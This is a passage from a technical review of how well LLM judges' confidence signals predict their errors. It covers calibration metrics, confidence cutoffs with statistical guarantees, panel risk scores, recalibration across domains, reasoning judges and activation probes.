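The size of these errors depends on the benchmark. Afrin and Shihab also prove that calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. GPT-4o was right on only about 50% of the pairs, so an average confidence near 90% guarantees an error of at least about 40 points. With the same confidence on a benchmark where it was right 85% of the time, the error could be as low as 5 points. Across the 14 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the calibration error of stated confidence is about −0.92, so ranking the models by calibration mostly ranks them by accuracy.

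The weakest judges' results are also hard to interpret. Mistral-Nemo was right on 20% of the pairs and GPT-4.1-nano on 27%, both well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Poor judgement alone doesn't easily explain this. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, for example if replies in the wrong format count as errors.

The paper proposes its own metric, TH-Score, because ECE gives no special weight to the very confident verdicts that a user would accept without checking:

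TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts

Both quantities cover only verdicts whose confidence is within 10 points of 0 or 100. For GPT-4.1, 38% of verdicts fell in these ranges and 83.5% of those were correct, which gives a score of 15.1. The published scores are about half what the formula gives, so GPT-4.1's is listed as 7.55. The score is negative when accuracy in these ranges is below 50%.

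TH-Score usefully combines how many verdicts a user could accept with how good those verdicts are. But it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, so it isn't really a measure of calibration. Suppose two judges are both right 80% of the time. The first reports 0.95 confidence on every verdict and scores 35.0. The second reports 0.95 on half of its verdicts and 0.65 on the rest, and its accuracy matches its confidence in both halves. It scores lower, at 28.4, even though its confidence is better calibrated and more informative.

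The paper's method for reducing overconfidence has another model read several judges' verdicts and explanations and make the final decision. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE was 6.4 points, compared with 80.0% and 10.8 points for a majority vote. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 49.7% and ECE was 44 points, so the method depends heavily on the model that combines the verdicts.

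### Accepting only the confident verdicts

A user who wants a judge to agree with people at least 90% of the time can accept its confident verdicts and send the rest elsewhere. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a four-step method for choosing the confidence cutoff with a statistical guarantee.

The simulated annotators method prompts the judge five times, each time with five comparisons labelled by a different person, and averages the resulting label probabilities. If the five prompts give A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.35, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.70, whereas a single prompt could have given 0.95.

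To test confidence cutoffs, the user collects human verdicts on a calibration set, which has 500 pairs in the main experiments. The procedure starts with a very high cutoff, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on pairs where its confidence is above the cutoff. It then computes an upper bound that the true disagreement rate has at most a 10% chance of exceeding.

The search lowers the confidence cutoff until the upper bound on the judge's disagreement rate is too high. For a target of 90% agreement, the bound can be at most 10%. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of the 200 pairs above a cutoff, the observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 9%, so the cutoff passes. If a lower cutoff admits 300 pairs with 27 disagreements, the observed rate is 9% but the bound is about 11.5%, so the search stops and keeps the last cutoff that passed.

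**The remaining pairs go to a stronger judge.** The experiments started with Mistral-7B, continued with GPT-3.5 and ended with GPT-4 Turbo, each with its own confidence cutoff. Pairs on which no judge was confident enough received no verdict.

The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration set, the accepted verdicts will match human verdicts at the target rate. It covers the accepted verdicts as a group, so any one of them can still be wrong. It also assumes that new pairs resemble the calibration set.

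On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with human preferences, Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data with a target of 90%. The procedure met the target in 90.8% of the splits and returned a verdict on 55.7% of pairs. More than half of those verdicts came from the two cheaper judges. Accepting every GPT-4 Turbo verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 met the target in only 42% of splits, and using the observed disagreement rate instead of its upper bound met it in only 47.5%.

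Any sensible confidence measure can be used in this procedure, but a better one lets the user accept more verdicts. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on TL;DR and on AlpacaEval, which contains chatbot answers:

| Confidence measure | ECE, AlpacaEval | AUROC, AlpacaEval | ECE, TL;DR | AUROC, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
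| Five prompts, examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Simulated annotators more than halved the calibration error, but most of that improvement remained when the examples had random labels. This suggests that averaging over five different prompts matters more than imitating five different people. The real labels still helped, especially on TL;DR.

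### When confidence is in the wrong order

The search for a cutoff works best if agreement with people rises steadily with confidence. However, in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that raising the cutoff on simulated annotators' confidence sometimes lowered agreement for Llama-3 8B on Chatbot Arena.

They train a small neural network to give higher confidence to verdicts that match human ones. Its inputs are the judge's label probabilities under many different sets of examples, and its training penalises each pair of verdicts in which confidence in the wrong one is higher than, or nearly as high as, confidence in the right one. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, Llama-3 70B's AUROC was 0.55 with token probability, 0.65 with simulated annotators and 0.69 with the trained network. The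 network needs 155 prompts per item, compared with five for simulated annotators, because it uses all 31 non-empty subsets of each of the five annotators' five examples.

Jin and colleagues then repeated the guarantee experiments with a target of 85% and newer judges (Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B):

| Dataset | Met the target, simulated annotators | Met the target, trained network |
|---|---|---|
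| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% |

The guarantee is for success at least 90% of the time, so both methods fell short on two of the four datasets. Badly ordered confidence is unlikely to fully explain this, because for a single judge the search gets past a cutoff with too much disagreement at most 10% of the time, whatever the order. Bad ordering should therefore mostly make the search stop early and accept fewer verdicts. Some failures may come from measuring agreement on a limited test sample, where it can miss the target by chance.

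### Panels that agree and are wrong

Disagreement among several judges is another natural warning sign, but it can't reveal a mistake that they all make. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a risk score called SCUR for individual panel verdicts. It requires no human labels. They fit a model much like the earlier formula for a single judge, with a shared signal for each item and a separate scale and lean for each judge. Three quantities then go into the score:

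- how close the panel's average predicted probability is to an even split
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its probability is from what the other judges' answers predict
- how much the probabilities change when the researchers swap the answers or reword the rubric

SCUR converts each quantity to a percentile and combines them so that one very unusual value is enough to raise the risk. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge preferred answer A but people preferred B. The verdict was unusually sensitive to changes in the conditions, so SCUR gave it a risk of 0.967 out of 1 despite the unanimous vote.

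Ba and colleagues compared SCUR with simpler measures, including the entropy of the panel's average probability. The last two columns show the error rate among the half of verdicts that each method considers safest:

| Benchmark | Error rate, all verdicts | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, SCUR | Error rate, safest half by entropy | Error rate, safest half by SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 22.9% | 19.5% |
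| MMLU | 23.0% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 8.1% | 7.9% |

Keeping only the half of the verdicts that SCUR rates safer helps considerably, but simply averaging the judges' probabilities gives most of the same benefit. SCUR's advantage over averaging was clearer on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. Even so, almost a fifth of the verdicts it rated safest on Chatbot Arena contradicted the human preference.

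### Recalibrating on one task and judging another

A confidence correction fitted to a judge's labelled verdicts on one task may not work on another. Afrin and Shihab prompted 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, across eight domains including mathematics, code and summarisation. They fitted corrections in one domain and applied them in another.

In the main set of 448 such transfers, with eight judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters, Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. The added number partly reflects how often answers in the original domain were correct, so it can be wrong in a domain where answers are correct more or less often. Temperature scaling, which has no added number, worsened the score in 13% of cases. Fitting the temperature on 16 labelled items from the new domain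 reduced this to 9%.

Correcting a judge's confidence with labels from another domain was no safer when the judge was stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best uncorrected Brier score, 0.232, but Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened it by 0.052 on average. Fitting it on 16 labels from the new domain improved the score by the same amount. Each domain had only 40 items, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single transfer.

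Recalibration that improves the Brier score can also make decisions worse if the cutoff stays the same. In one test, the user accepted an answer when the judge gave it a probability of at least 0.5. Platt scaling pushed many scores below that cutoff, so the share accepted fell from 74% to 37%. The average penalty per decision, counting both errors and answers left undecided, rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

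### Judges that reason before answering

Many current judges write an explanation before their verdict. Each new token depends on everything before it, so the verdict token's probability depends on the explanation. For a judge that writes reasoning r, the overall probability of choosing A is:

```
p(A | prompt) = sum over possible r of  p(r | prompt) × p(A | prompt, r)
```

Suppose a judge argues for A in 70% of runs and for B in the rest, then gives the verdict its argument supports with a probability of 0.999. Its overall probability of choosing A is about 0.70, but the verdict token in any one run has a probability of 0.999. The token's probability leaves out the uncertainty over which argument the judge writes, because the argument is already written when the judge reaches the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the token as transcribing a commitment the judge has already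 made in prose.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* that asking judges to reason before giving a verdict raised the confidence of the verdict token every time. They interpret this as a reduction in uncertainty, but the extra confidence didn't reliably indicate accuracy. On 220 comparisons about the 2024 Olympics, six general-purpose judges that reasoned first had average confidences between 0.97 and 0.99, while their F1 scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. PandaLM-7B, trained to give its verdict first, had a slightly higher F1 score than Prometheus2-7B, trained to reason first (0.56 versus 0.52), even though its confidence was much lower (0.71 versus 0.97).

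*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found the same saturation in GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote an analysis and a verdict in a structured format. On three public datasets of factual claims and summaries, at least 99.4% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999, and the AUROC was between 0.37 and 0.52. A saturated token probability can still be useful, because AUROC depends only on the order of the values. On seven quality checks from the job site Indeed, where the researchers work, the same model's token probability had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.995. One of the higher values, 0.91, came from a check with only about six errors in 476 verdicts.

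Many services don't return these probabilities. Qi and colleagues report that no version of Claude provided them as of March 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models didn't return them when reasoning was on, and GPT-5.4 provided them only with reasoning turned off.

Contextual calibration corrects the probability of a single answer token, so in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) consider both it and batch calibration inapplicable to reasoning judges. A reasoning judge given "N/A" would first write about the missing text, and its verdict token would follow from that explanation. Even if the measured shift were correct, it would seldom matter. For example, a probability of 0.999 corresponds to log-odds of 6.9, and subtracting a shift of 0.8 leaves 6.1, which is still a probability of about 0.998.

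Batch calibration fails in a similar way. If every verdict has log-odds of 6.9 or −6.9 and the judge picks A 70% of the time, the average is 2.8. Subtracting this leaves 4.1 for every A verdict and −9.7 for every B verdict, so no verdict changes. In this case, logit-marginal calibration is also preference fairness multiplied by a constant, and entropy-based confidence is close to zero for good and bad judges alike. A reasoning judge can still favour one position, but the preference affects which argument it writes, so it shows up in the verdicts and not in the token probabilities.

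One alternative is to leave out the reasoning, which usually made probability-weighted scores more accurate in the earlier experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi. This won't work for users who need the explanation or for tasks that the judge can't do without reasoning.

### Substitutes for the verdict token

Stated confidence takes almost no extra compute, while repeated sampling multiplies the compute by the number of runs. A linear probe requires only one run, but it needs labelled verdicts and access to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Radharapu and colleagues train a linear regression to predict whether the verdict is right from the activations at the last token, minimising the Brier score. They also ask the judge to express its uncertainty before the verdict, which gives the probe more information.

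They trained the probes on human preferences and on answers with known correctness, then tested them on JudgeBench. These are the AUROC values for five of their judges. J1 Qwen 32B is a version of Qwen fine-tuned for judging, and repeated sampling here means semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between runs:

| Judge | Maximum token probability | Stated confidence | Repeated sampling | Linear probe |
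|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Token probability predicts wrong verdicts at close to chance for four of the five judges. The probe does better, but it hardly improves on asking the judge how confident it is. None of these signals works well for Llama 8B.

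The probe's advantage is mainly in calibration. This table compares the expected calibration error on JudgeBench with that on RewardBench, an easier benchmark. Repeated sampling here means the share of ten runs that return the majority verdict:

| Judge | JudgeBench: stated | JudgeBench: sampling | JudgeBench: probe | RewardBench: stated | RewardBench: sampling | RewardBench: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
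| Llama 8B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Llama 70B | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The order largely reverses on RewardBench. The judges are right more often there, so their high stated confidence happens to match their accuracy, while the probe is too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is desirable where a confident mistake would be harmful. The reversal fits Afrin and Shihab's finding that calibration learned on one task may not hold on another.

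When neither probabilities nor activations are available, a user can check the judge's written reasoning for signs of error. VERDI, Qi and colleagues' method for judges that check claims against a source, measures how many reasoning steps support the final verdict, how evenly the individual claims split, and how many quotations appear in the source. A regression trained on labelled verdicts combines these with simpler features such as length and hedging words. On 500 fact-checking claims, VERDI had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.58 for a method that samples five lines of reasoning. On 500 summaries, the gap was smaller, at 0.67 against 0.65. With GPT-5.4-mini on three of Indeed's checks, VERDI flagged 18% to 23% of verdicts and caught 71% to 88% of the errors. It did poorly on a check for exaggerated promises (an AUROC of 0.46 with GPT-4.1-mini), where there was little evidence to verify.

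### When only a few verdicts can be checked

AUROC can hide differences that matter when the review budget is small. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove that, for a given error rate, it depends only on the share of errors caught averaged over every possible budget:

average share of errors caught = (error rate / 2) + (1 − error rate) × AUROC

A signal's performance when people review 80% of the verdicts therefore counts as much as its performance when they review 5%.

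Three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and judged their own solutions. The probability of a "yes" verdict was then compared with a probe trained on the activations behind that verdict. With a 5% budget, the probe caught more errors than the probability did in all six combinations of model and dataset. The gain ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points of all errors, with a median of 7.4. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two signals did not clearly differ in AUROC, but the probe caught an additional 9.3 percentage points of the errors.

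Even with a perfect signal, people can't catch more errors than the number of verdicts they check. If 200 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong and people check 50, at least 150 errors remain among the 950 unchecked verdicts, an error rate of at least 15.8%. The probes also need labels from the task at hand. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one mathematics dataset and used it on the other, its AUROC was lower than that of a probe trained on the target dataset. This was true for every model and in both directions. The models' numerical precision and the permitted solution length also changed with the dataset, so the different problems may not be the only cause.
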